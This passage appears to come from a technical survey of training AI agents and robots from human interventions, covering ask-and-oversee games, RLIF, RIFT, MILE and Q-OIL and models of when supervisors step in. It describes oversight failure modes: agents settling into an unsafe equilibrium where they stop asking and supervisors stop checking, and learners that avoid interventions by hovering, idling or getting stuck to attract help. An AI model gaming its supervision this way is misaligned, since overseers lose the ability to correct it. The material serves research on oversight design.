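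The supervisor could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal. If the agent asked and the supervisor oversaw, the program chose a random action that did not enter the lava. The shared reward subtracted 50 for a violation, 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing, and 0.05 for each step. Each player adjusted only its own policy, using policy gradient, which makes choices more likely if they lead to higher returns.

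The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. At first, the agent asked about half the time and the supervisor oversaw about half the time, and both rates settled at 28.2%. The agent learned to ask before the danger was immediate. On its third step, it asked for a correction because continuing down the corridor would eventually have led to lava, and a move to the right opened a safe path across the grass.

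Random corrections were therefore enough to make a dangerous policy safe, as long as they came at the right moments. But the supervisor still had to intervene on more than a quarter of the steps, and this rate would not fall with experience because the base policy would keep heading for the lava. An engineer could retrain the base policy on the corrections, as Sirius does, but the theorems assume that the base policy stays fixed.

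Overman and Bayati repeated the experiment with unequal penalties. Only the agent was penalized for asking, by 0.05, and only the supervisor was penalized for overseeing, by 0.5. The agent then asked on about 40% of steps, while the supervisor oversaw on only about 32%. There were still no violations at the end of training. This is one reason to train two policies instead of a single program that makes both choices, because the best policies for the two players differ when their penalties differ.

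### A test with software agents

The main experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small decision problem with about ten states. Most states were safe, but two or three were risky because the user's request was ambiguous or the next action could do harm.

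In one scenario, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to give everyone on an emailed invitation access to the front door. The assistant has a 0.8 probability of admitting the wrong people, which carries a penalty of 40. The user also hasn't said when access should end, so there is a 0.75 probability that the assistant will grant it permanently, with the same penalty. Finishing the task earns 30. If the assistant always plays, its expected payoff is 30 − 32 − 30 = −32.

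Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 3, so doing both at every step is also a mistake, with an expected reward of about −18. Overman and Bayati give a reward of about 21 for asking only at the two risky points. That figure seems to leave out one of the two checks and the 30% chance that the first check ends the task early. Including both lowers it to between 10 and 13, still much better than either extreme.

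Two copies of Qwen3-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, learned the two roles. One played the agent and the other played the human supervisor. Each had its own small set of trainable weights, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. They trained on 114 scenarios, and the researchers tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average results were:

| | Risky states | Safe states |
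|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Supervisor oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The two models therefore learned to coordinate without communicating, and this coordination carried over to new scenarios. How often the agent asked in safe states varied more between runs than the average suggests. It asked less than 1% of the time in five runs but 19.3% of the time in another.

The setup was easier than a real deployment. The agent's prompt included an instruction to ask if a task was ambiguous or risky, and the supervisor's included similar advice. As a result, both models already made the right choice in about 85% of risky states before training. Much of what they learned was to stop interfering in safe states, where they initially made the right choice 40–50% of the time. The descriptions of risky states also included clues to what made them risky. For instance, the description of the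 second risky point in the party scenario included the fact that the user had given no end time.

There were no borderline cases either, since even the mildest combination of risk and penalty had an expected cost of 9, compared with 6 for asking and overseeing. A real assistant would face many actions where the expected cost of the risk was about equal to the cost of checking.

The largest gap is that no people took part. The supervisor was a model that received the same reward as the agent and, unlike a person, was not subject to fatigue or lapses in attention. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human supervisors to future work.

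### Why the theorems do not exclude the unsafe outcome

Both experiments ended with the players cooperating, but the theorems do not guarantee this. A single decision is enough to show the problem. This calculation is not in Overman and Bayati's work, but it uses the penalty and the costs of asking and overseeing from Lavaland. Suppose that the proposed action has a 0.5 probability of causing a violation, and that a correction removes the danger completely. The expected shared reward is then:

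| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −25 | −25.1 |
| Agent asks | −25.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the supervisor to oversee. Neither player can improve on it alone, because the reward falls to −25.1 if the agent switches to playing or the supervisor switches to trusting. But they can also get stuck with the agent playing and the supervisor trusting, because if only one of them switches, the reward drops by 0.1 and nothing else changes.

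Both pairs are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing policy alone. Leonardos and colleagues prove that players who learn independently by policy gradient in a Markov potential game will get close to a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be the best one. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues prove in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that, in games with a shared reward, this kind of learning can get stuck at any equilibrium where each player would do worse by changing alone.

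Peshkin and colleagues discuss a game in which the first player chooses between a safe route worth 5 and a route on which both players then choose an action. The second route is worth 10 if their actions match and -10 if they don't. If the second player chooses at random, the first does better on the safe route. The second player then never has to choose, so has no reason to settle on an action. Similarly, a supervisor whom the agent never asks gains nothing from being ready to answer.

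The local alignment theorem holds in the one-step example but does not rule out a violation. If the supervisor trusts and the agent switches from ask to play, both players' expected reward rises from −25.1 to −25. The agent gains independence and the supervisor is no worse off, as the theorem guarantees, but there is still a 50% chance of a violation. The second theorem covers only safe policies, so it does not apply to play and trust. The result about large penalties identifies the pair with the highest return, here ask and oversee, but learning may not reach it.

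Which equilibrium the players reach depends on where they start. Suppose the supervisor oversees with probability q. The agent's expected reward is

- −25 − 0.1q if it plays, and
- −25(1 − q) − 0.1 − 0.1q if it asks.

Asking is better by 25q − 0.1, so the agent should ask whenever q is above 0.1/25 = 0.004. By the same calculation, the supervisor should oversee whenever the probability that the agent asks is above 0.004. If both probabilities start above this threshold, each player has a reason to cooperate more, and learning moves them toward asking and overseeing.

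*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which each stable equilibrium has its own region of starting points that lead to it through learning. In this example, almost all possible starting points lead to the safe equilibrium. The Lavaland policies started near 50%, more than a hundred times the threshold, which helps explain why they learned to cooperate.

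*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides and reduces the payoff for overseeing only when the agent asks. Applying this payoff rule to the table would not remove the unsafe equilibrium of play and trust. Play and oversee would be worth −25, the same as play and trust, so the supervisor would gain nothing by switching from trust to oversee.

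The threshold is so low because the danger is so great. In general, asking pays when

q > cₐ / (pλ),

where p is the probability that the proposed action causes a violation. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.5, play and trust is worth −0.5. Ask and oversee is still better at −0.2, but the threshold rises from 0.004 to 0.2. If the supervisor oversees only 10% of the time, the agent now does better by never asking. Once it stops asking, the supervisor does better by never overseeing. A deployed robot whose proposals are dangerous only one time in a hundred could therefore settle into the unsafe equilibrium much more easily than the policies in Lavaland.

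## Whether avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task

Penalising interventions teaches a robot its task only if the supervisor also stops behaviour that is safe but useless. If the operator of a warehouse robot presses stop only to prevent accidents, the robot can avoid interventions by waiting at the end of an aisle all day and delivering no boxes. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), an early version of *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describes three robots that are all doing badly. One is about to hit a wall, one is following a wrong but safe path, and one is stuck near a place that successful robots pass through. A supervisor might stop only one or two of them.

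### Policies as points in a polytope

Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is how often the policy visits state s and takes action a there. As with rewards, later visits count for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Since φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops action a in state s, the expected discounted number of interventions is

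I = Σ μ(s, a) φ(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This formula is linear in μ. If one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its number of interventions does too.

An occupancy measure has no negative entries, and its visits to each state must match the starts in that state plus the arrivals from the previous step. Both conditions are linear, so the occupancy measures of all policies fill a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The points that minimize a linear function over a polytope form a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a larger flat part of the boundary or the whole polytope, so the occupancy measures of the policies with the fewest interventions form a face.

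Suppose the robot at the end of the aisle repeatedly makes the same decision. It can take the long route, take the shortcut across the forklift lane, or wait, and it always ends up back where it started. Its occupancy measure is then the fraction of decisions in which it picks each action, and the possible policies form a triangle with one corner for each action. If the operator stops only the shortcut, the policies without interventions form the edge between "always take the long route" and "always wait". A learner that counts only interventions scores every policy on that edge equally.

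### How much a supervisor's stops reveal

The informativeness of an intervention strategy is how closely it limits the policies that avoid intervention to good ones. If the operator also stops the robot for waiting, the set of policies that avoid intervention shrinks to one, in which the robot always takes the long route.

The difference grows with the size of the problem. With 100 states, five actions in each, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state, the polytope has 100 × (5 − 1) = 400 dimensions. An expert who stops every non-optimal action leaves a single point if each state has only one best action, so avoiding interventions solves the task. An expert who stops only one bad action in one state leaves a face with 399 dimensions, so the learner knows to avoid that action but knows almost nothing else about the task.

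A large face is a problem only if some of its policies do the job badly, for example by waiting, wandering or going in circles. In that case, the stops provide no way to tell these policies from the good ones.

### What RLIF and RIFT choose from the remaining policies

When many policies avoid interventions, something else in the algorithm determines which one it learns. Modern reinforcement learning methods often encourage exploration by adding a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RLIF, which uses interventions as its only reward, in effect maximises entropy with zero reward over the part of the polytope that is still allowed. In the aisle example, the learned policy would take the long route half the time and wait the other half.

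Their own method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), chooses from the same face by maximising entropy plus a reward of log π₀(a | s), where π₀ is the prior policy. This reward is 0 for an action the prior would certainly take and falls as the action becomes less likely. An action with prior probability 0.6 gets about −0.5, and one with prior probability 0.1 gets about −2.3.

Suppose the prior takes the long route 60% of the time, the shortcut 30% and waits 10%. Once the stops have ruled out the shortcut, RIFT keeps the other two actions in their original six-to-one ratio, so the robot takes the long route about 86% of the time, compared with 50% under RLIF.

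### The RIFT algorithm

RIFT looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The weight ω determines how strongly the prior counts. Setting it to 0 gives RLIF's objective. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy until it finishes or the supervisor stops it.
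2. The software stores every step, with a reward of −1 if the supervisor stopped it and 0 otherwise.
3. Once there are enough data, an existing method called residual Q-learning estimates Qᴿ(s, a), the value of each action under the new objective, apart from the divergence at that step.
4. The new policy chooses actions in proportion to π₀(a | s) · exp(Qᴿ(s, a)/ω).

With ω at 1, a penalty of −1 multiplies the shortcut's weight by about 0.37, and its share falls from 30% to 14%. With ω at 0.1, the share is practically zero. Residual Q-learning works without access to the reward the prior was trained on, so the prior can come from imitation, simulation or hand-written rules. But if the prior gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the formula leaves it at zero.

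How the software records a stop also matters. RIFT gives the stopped step a target value of −1 + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the state the robot had reached. If the software treated the stop as the end of the episode, the robot would earn nothing afterward and the target would be −1. Pronovost and colleagues tried ending the episode at each stop with the penalty set to zero. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode acted as a penalty because it removed everything the policy could have earned later.

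The experiments also used a cruder version of the prior than the theory does. Training on the prior's actual probabilities was unstable, so the researchers replaced them with a narrow bell curve around the prior's preferred action. With ω at its usual 0.001, this amounts to a penalty of 0.2 times the squared distance from that action. The penalty is the same no matter how uncertain the prior was.

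### What RIFT guarantees

The prior has no divergence from itself, so its score under RIFT's objective is simply −I(π₀), minus its expected interventions. The best policy π̂ must score at least as well, and therefore

I(π̂) ≤ I(π₀) − ωK,

where K is the expected discounted sum of the divergences between π̂ and π₀. If the prior causes 0.5 interventions, K is 100 and ω is 0.001, the new policy causes at most 0.4.

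This guarantees fewer interventions but not better performance on the task. Suppose a different prior takes the long route 10% of the time, the shortcut 60% and waits 30%. If three in ten shortcuts end in a collision, the robot delivers a box on 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 52% of its decisions. After the operator's stops have removed the shortcut, RIFT keeps the one-to-three ratio between the long route and waiting, so the robot takes the long route 25% of the time and waits 75%. Deliveries fall by more than half. RLIF would do better here because it splits decisions evenly between the two remaining actions.

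The early version of the paper has a second result, about closeness to an expert. It measures how unlikely the policy makes the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. A small intervention penalty reduces this distance if

Σ φ(s, a) (μ̂(s, a) − μ*(s, a)) > 0,

where μ̂ and μ* are the occupancy measures of the current policy and the expert. In words, the supervisor must be more inclined to stop the current policy than to stop the expert. Even a supervisor who sees only where the robot is, and not its commands, can meet this condition. The robot that now mostly waits has also moved closer to an expert who always takes the long route, since it takes that route 25% of the time instead of 10%. The result also covers only small changes in reward, while the experiments combine a penalty of 1 with an ω of 0.001.

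### A lander that avoided the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods mainly on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. All the experts in their experiments were simulated. In most tests, a program with a near-optimal policy pressed stop if the learner's action was worse than its own by more than a threshold B:

Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a) > B.

This resembles the supervisor in RLIF's theory, with B in place of the margin δ. The researchers used thresholds of 5, 3 and 1 for stops of low, medium and high informativeness, and chose these values based on how well RLIF performed with them. They trained the priors to imitate demonstrations, and one prior landed successfully about half the time.

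In tests without a supervisor, RIFT had higher success rates than RLIF, and its advantage was largest when the stops were least informative. Both methods started from the same prior policy, but RLIF had no mechanism to keep it from forgetting what that policy could do.

The reason is easier to see when the supervisor follows a simple rule. The researchers recorded flights by the expert and marked ranges that it never entered, for example in its horizontal position or vertical speed. A program then stopped the learner whenever it entered a marked range. Both methods learned to avoid interventions and would have looked successful by that measure alone, but RLIF stayed away from the ground, while RIFT landed. RLIF also behaved differently from one training run to the next, as expected from the geometry when many policies satisfy the objective equally well.

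RIFT still made mistakes the rule did not cover. When the program monitored only the horizontal position, some RIFT landers avoided every forbidden range but crashed into the ground.

The researchers also tried speed limits so strict that the expert would have broken them. The theory does not cover this case, but RIFT adapted. Its landers came down more slowly than those flown by the expert or the prior policy, and some that missed the pad circled back for a second attempt, which neither of those policies had done.

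The results were similar on two walking tasks. In Half Cheetah, where a flat, two-legged figure has to run as fast as it can, the policy trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, and the one trained with RIFT ran faster. RIFT also did better in Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot has to cross uneven ground.

In these tests, "RLIF" means RIFT with ω set to 0, trained only on emergency stops. The original RLIF also learns from what the expert does after taking over, and Luo and colleagues list the need to train on both kinds of data as one of its limitations. Those expert actions, and the demonstrations Luo and colleagues put in the log, also provide information about the task. The lander test therefore shows that the penalty alone can fail, but the full version of RLIF might have landed.

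### Late, missed and mistaken stops

Pronovost and colleagues also made the simulated supervisor less reliable. The table gives success rates for Lunar Lander.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
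| Wrongly stops 90% of good flights | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops 98% of good flights | 43% | 78% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied so much between runs that many of the differences in its column could be due to chance, but it clearly failed at a delay of 32 steps. A stop that comes this late penalises actions that had little to do with the mistake. RIFT's results barely worsened, presumably because the prior still favoured moving towards the pad. Each test used one fixed delay, whereas people's reaction times vary.

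Missed stops do little harm to RIFT because they only weaken the penalty. If the supervisor misses 80% of bad steps, the average reward on those steps is −0.2 instead of −1, which is still lower than the reward on good steps. Training also lasted 2.5 million steps, so even a supervisor who caught 1% of mistakes had many chances to stop the lander. A person supervising a robot for an hour would have far fewer chances.

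Mistaken stops do more damage because they end the flight, so the learner never sees what would have followed. The chance of a mistaken stop also grows with the length of the flight. If flights last 250 steps, a supervisor with a just under 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each step will interrupt about 90% of good flights. RIFT lost its clear advantage only when almost no flight was allowed to finish.

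### When the prior adds nothing

To check that the prior was the source of RIFT's advantage, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior from scratch with the intervention penalty as its only reward, so it would add no information beyond the interventions. It landed about half the time, as often as the prior in the earlier test, but RIFT gained no meaningful advantage over RLIF by staying close to it. A prior's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of its usefulness, which depends on whether the prior was trained on something the interventions don't provide, such as demonstrations.

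With a random prior, RIFT did worse than RLIF because its objective favoured staying close to meaningless behaviour. With ω at 100, the policy stayed near the prior and did not improve.

The best value of ω was higher when the stops were less informative. Engineers cannot measure informativeness directly because they do not know φ, but they may not need to, since values within about a factor of ten of the best one worked nearly as well in these tests.

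### The car that never left its starting point

A similar failure occurred with a real person as the supervisor. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to drive a simulated car from one experienced driver's takeovers, without a task reward. The method raises the value of the driver's actions, lowers the value of the actions the driver overrides, and penalises the policy for disturbing the traffic behind the car. It also uses HACO's takeover cost, which is based on the cosine similarity between the policy's action and the driver's.

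If the policy sets steering and throttle to (0.6, 0.8) and the driver chooses (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.96 and the cost is only 0.04. Huang and colleagues compared this graded cost with a constant one and with none at all:

| Takeover cost | Success on new roads | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | 85% | 354 |
| Constant, always 1 | 2% | 25 |
| None | 2% | 82 |

With the constant cost, the car learned to stay at its starting point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause was badly timed takeovers, the problem HACO's graded cost was meant to solve.

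A parked car incurs neither cost as long as the driver doesn't take over, so the graded cost did not penalize standing still any more heavily. It probably worked by lowering the expected cost of moving, so that what the car learned from the driver's actions could outweigh it. The graded cost can't be used with an emergency stop, which provides no human action to compare with the car's.

Removing the penalty caused the opposite problem. Because takeovers raised the values the car was learning from, it drove straight at the edge of the road, where the driver had to take over.

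The researchers ran each alternative only once, but the gap between 85% and 2% is too large to be ordinary variation. Li and colleagues had also found, when they tested HACO, that a constant cost left the car at its starting point. It is unclear how independent the two results are. For another variant, in which the driver took over less often, both papers report a success rate of 39.7%, with an average return of 219 in one and 220 in the other, which is surprisingly close for separate experiments with people.

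### Stops alongside a task reward

A learner can also use a reward for the task to find a good policy among those that avoid interventions. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) combined such a reward with emergency stops, which kept the learner out of states that an expert would not visit. The learner used the reward to decide what to do in the remaining states. It needed far less data, but its final policy was slightly worse, since the forbidden states may include some that the best policy would use. The stops didn't have to specify the task, so even an automatic trigger built from recordings of an expert was good enough.

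*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined takeovers with a reward and a prior on a real robot hand with 16 joints. The operator took over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on an object. A hand that never reached for anything would therefore never cause a takeover, so the robot had to learn the task from the reward for finishing it and from the prior, which imitated 15 to 30 demonstrations.

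In WHIRL, Yin and colleagues use a network to predict the probability that the operator will take over at the next step. They train the policy to avoid actions with a high predicted probability, but keep the prediction out of the Q function. They argue that a takeover penalty in the reward would change which policy is best, and could make the hand avoid even harmless ways of approaching an object, because takeovers partly reflect the operator's habits. *Q-OIL* separates the intervention signal from the task reward for a similar reason, although it treats interventions as hints about where to explore. One of its critics gives extra value to the operator's guidance, while the other learns from the task reward alone, so the extra value does not spread to states where nobody intervened.

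Across five grasping and drawer-opening tasks, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts without help. A similar method that learned from takeovers without predicting them succeeded in 93. Part of the gain came from WHIRL's other predictions, about movement and reward. When Yin and colleagues removed only the takeover prediction's influence on the policy, interventions took longer to stop on the two tasks they tested. The same operator supervised every run and knew which method was running, and each method was trained once per task.

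### What each method has to assume

RLIF needs a supervisor who eventually stops every kind of bad policy and leaves at least one good policy alone. The supervisor in its theory nearly meets this requirement. A person watching a robot spend five seconds fitting a peg into a hole may also nearly meet it, because the robot has little time for harmless but useless behaviour, and such behaviour is easy to notice. Someone watching a delivery robot for an eight-hour shift is more likely to intervene only when something is about to go wrong.

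RIFT requires less of the supervisor but more of the prior. The prior must give some probability to good actions, and it must not make too many mistakes that the supervisor overlooks, because RIFT preserves those. Deployed policies usually meet the first condition, since engineers have normally trained them on demonstrations or in simulation and rarely deploy a policy that cannot do the task at all. Whether they meet the second depends on the deployment. For example, if the prior often waits for no reason and the operator doesn't intervene, the updated policy will keep waiting.

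Neither method works if the supervisor tends to stop good behavior rather than bad, for example by halting the robot whenever it is about to finish the task. Both also treat φ as fixed during data collection, although an operator may become stricter or more relaxed during a shift.

The evidence against RLIF's assumption is stronger than the evidence for RIFT. A single lander that hovers without ever being stopped proves that a policy can avoid interventions without doing the task, even if a program rather than a person decides when to intervene. It is still unknown whether RIFT would do as well with a real operator, who can provide a few hundred stops but not millions of supervised steps.

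## When human supervisors actually intervene

RLIF, RIFT and EIL learn from the timing of interventions, so each depends on an assumption about the intervention strategy φ. If people intervene for reasons the method does not account for, both their interventions and the absence of interventions will give the learner a wrong training signal. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to compare these assumptions with what people do.

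### Three rules for when people step in

RLIF's rule is that people usually step in when the robot's action aᴿ is worse than their own, aᴴ, by more than a margin δ:

Q(s, aᴴ) − Q(s, aᴿ) > δ.

This justifies RLIF's penalty for the action just before a takeover. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not fully represent real people.

Pronovost and colleagues derive what a perfect signal of this kind would look like. Fine-tuning would turn the prior policy π₀ into the expert's policy πᴱ if each action earned an extra reward of

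α log πᴱ(a | s) − α log π₀(a | s),

where α sets the scale. Suppose α is 1 and the prior takes the shortcut 30% of the time, while an expert would take it 3% of the time. The extra reward for the shortcut is then about −2.3. An action that both policies choose equally often gets 0. Penalising interventions therefore comes closest to teaching the expert's policy if supervisors are most likely to stop the actions that the robot overuses most.

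EIL's rule is that people tolerate a region G of acceptable states and actions and step in when the robot leaves it:

φ(s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is outside G, and 0 if it is inside.

This justifies treating silence as approval, as EIL does. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), EIL treats as bad the stretch that begins shortly before the takeover and ends shortly before the expert gives back control.

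A third possibility is that supervisors weigh harm against effort and intervene if

expected loss if the robot continues > effort of intervening.

If supervisors intervene only when a mistake seems worth the trouble of correcting, the policy may have made mistakes even when they did not intervene. This assumption justifies fitting a model of the supervisor's decision and adjusting the policy until the model predicts both when the supervisor intervened in the log and when they did not.

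### MILE's model of the supervisor

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turn the third rule into a learning method, model-based intervention learning. They start from the fact that a supervisor usually has to decide before seeing what the robot does next. The supervisor therefore relies on a mental model π̂, which is their prediction of how likely the robot is to take each action. A supervisor who would take action a intervenes with probability

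Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c ),

where a′ is the robot's action as π̂ predicts it and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the expression in brackets is 0. This is a probit model, a standard way to describe yes-or-no choices.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose the supervisor would steer around the jar, an action worth 0, and thinks the robot has a 50% chance of hitting it. If hitting a glass jar is worth −8 and hitting a plastic one −2, the expected loss is 4 for glass and 1 for plastic. With c at 2, the supervisor intervenes with probability Φ(2), about 98%, for glass and Φ(−1), about 16%, for plastic. But a supervisor who trusts the robot too much and puts the chance of a collision at 10% expects to lose only 0.8 for the glass jar,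 and intervenes about 12% of the time.

The robot doesn't know Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln πᴴ(a | s) − ln πᴴ(a′ | s).

They can therefore replace values with the supervisor's action probabilities, and the method needs no reward function. One neural network represents the mental model. A second represents the supervisor's policy πᴴ and also becomes the robot's new policy. Training minimises

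J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂,

with λ at 0.5. J₁ measures how badly the probit formula predicts whether the supervisor intervened at each step, and it adjusts both networks. J₂ measures how unlikely the policy makes the supervisor's corrections, and it adjusts only the policy. After training, only the policy goes to work on the robot.

J₁ lets the policy learn from moments when the supervisor does not intervene. If the formula predicts an intervention that did not happen, training can raise the policy's probability for the action the supervisor expected, but it can also change the mental model so that the supervisor appears to have expected something better. The log alone is not enough to fully distinguish a supervisor who approved of the robot's action from one who wrongly expected a good one. On the real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık first trained the mental model on the same three attempts that each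 supervisor had watched, which should reduce this ambiguity.

### How MILE performed

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in simulation on landing a spacecraft and on using a robot arm to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. After one round of training on up to 15 attempts, MILE did best or tied for best on every task. On the drawer and peg tasks, they also retrained after every attempt. MILE matched the simulated supervisor's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it, while most other methods fell short of it. However, the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which favoured MILE over methods with different assumptions.

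The test on a real arm did not have this problem. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, and its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not do it. A person supervised three attempts per round. After four rounds (12 supervised attempts), MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods showed little or no improvement over the initial policy. The comparison left out RLIF, which had done worse in simulation.

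Ten people then supervised the same task as a test of the formula's predictions. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right about 60–70% of the time. MILE's formula did better than both that program and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Since the participants had all watched the initial policy beforehand, their mental models of it were probably more accurate than those of a supervisor facing an unfamiliar robot.

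Korkmaz and Bıyık list the assumption of an accurate mental model as a limitation. Another limitation is that the formula depends only on the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

### People react to stalled progress

The human data in *Q-OIL* suggest that the missing history matters. Eight people with experience controlling robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 steps. The researchers separately trained a reference policy and value function for each task and used them to score the robot's actions.

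As mentioned earlier, takeovers tended to follow stalled progress, not unusually bad actions. The researchers measured progress as V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), the change in the value of the robot's situation over the last k steps. Progress was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. The researchers therefore propose the rule

φₜ = p₁ if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and p₂ otherwise,

where p₁ is larger than p₂. They chose one k and one δ for all participants and tasks, then tested the rule on data they had held back. In the table, precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

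| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |
| The robot's action is bad | 11% | 45% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. The bad-action rule also beats chance, so individual mistakes still seem to matter. They may matter more where a mistake can hurt someone, since an operator beside a forklift lane would presumably not wait for progress to stall. Nothing in the simulation could break or cause injury, and the participants were watching for failure or insufficient progress.

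Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from a study in which 120 people watched a robot arm put blocks into holes and could push it by hand to correct it. They found that a model using seven features of the robot's motion, such as its direction and smoothness, predicted the timing of corrections better than a model using only the efficiency of its path. They conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion. But both models received the whole path, so while the comparison shows that people respond to more than efficiency, it does little to establish whether history matters.

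Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions in most of the tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the progress rule, because a robot can make good progress while far from its goal or get stuck near it.

### Why the present state is not enough

Suppose a gripper hovers above a pen, in a state with value 0.6. When it arrives, the value has risen from 0.4 over the last ten steps, so its progress is 0.2. If it is still hovering ten steps later, its progress is 0. With δ at 0.05, a supervisor who follows the progress rule will probably leave it alone on arrival and take over ten steps later. The state and action are the same both times, so no function φ(s, a) can describe this supervisor.

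RLIF would give hovering a reward of 0 at first and −1 later, and the learner would average the two. The average depends on how long the robot tends to hover, so it changes as the policy changes. The penalty also falls on whatever the robot was doing when the supervisor lost patience, even if it had just begun a good grasp. Q-learning can pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps, but it cannot distinguish a robot that has just arrived from one that is stuck unless the state includes the recent past.

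The geometry behind RIFT has the same weakness, because the expected number of interventions is linear in the occupancy measure only if φ depends on the current state and action alone. Engineers could restore linearity by including the last k steps in the state, but the learner would then have many more states to distinguish and need more data.

### How Q-OIL uses corrections

The participants' corrections were often poor as well as late. After a typical correction, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations that people had recorded in advance. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person stepped in. These scores depend on the learned value function, which may score a sound strategy too low if the reference policy does not use it.

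That is why *Q-OIL* uses corrections mainly to guide exploration. It does not penalise the action before a takeover and, unlike RLIF and MILE, needs a task reward r, such as 1 for success. Its task critic learns from this reward alone, while its optimistic critic learns toward the target

y = r + b·m + γ Qₜₐₛₖ(s′, a′),

where b is a bonus, m is 1 if a human controlled the step and 0 otherwise, and Qₜₐₛₖ is the task critic's estimate. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and a weak additional term encourages it to imitate the corrections.

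Suppose the bonus b is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the optimistic critic used its own estimate for the next state, the action before a takeover would gain 0.45, and the robot could learn to get stuck to get help. Using the task critic's estimate instead prevents this. In simulation, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a one-critic version's success rate fell as the bonus grew.

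Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL had the highest success rates. RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the same method without the bonus. On a pouring task, it succeeded in 70% of attempts with Q-OIL and 30% without the bonus, though each method had only ten test attempts. With Q-OIL, people controlled 18% of the training steps on the bottle task and 11% on the pouring task, compared with 25% and 24% without the bonus.

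These results support Q-OIL's way of using corrections, but they do not confirm the progress rule, which the researchers use to simulate supervisors and which is not part of the algorithm. When simulated supervisors followed this rule, the six methods ranked in the same order as with real people. The bad-action rule favoured HG-DAgger, and random interventions improved HIL-SERL's ranking. Simulated comparisons, including those that Luo and colleagues and Korkmaz and Bıyık used to support their own methods, can therefore depend heavily on the rule used to simulate interventions.

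### Late interventions

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, propose another rule that depends on history. Each step has a cost c(s, a), and the supervisor intervenes when the total over the last few steps exceeds a tolerance T:

c(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c(sₜ, aₜ) > T.

A focused supervisor has a lower tolerance, T, than a distracted one. A single disastrous action can exceed T, but small errors have to add up first.

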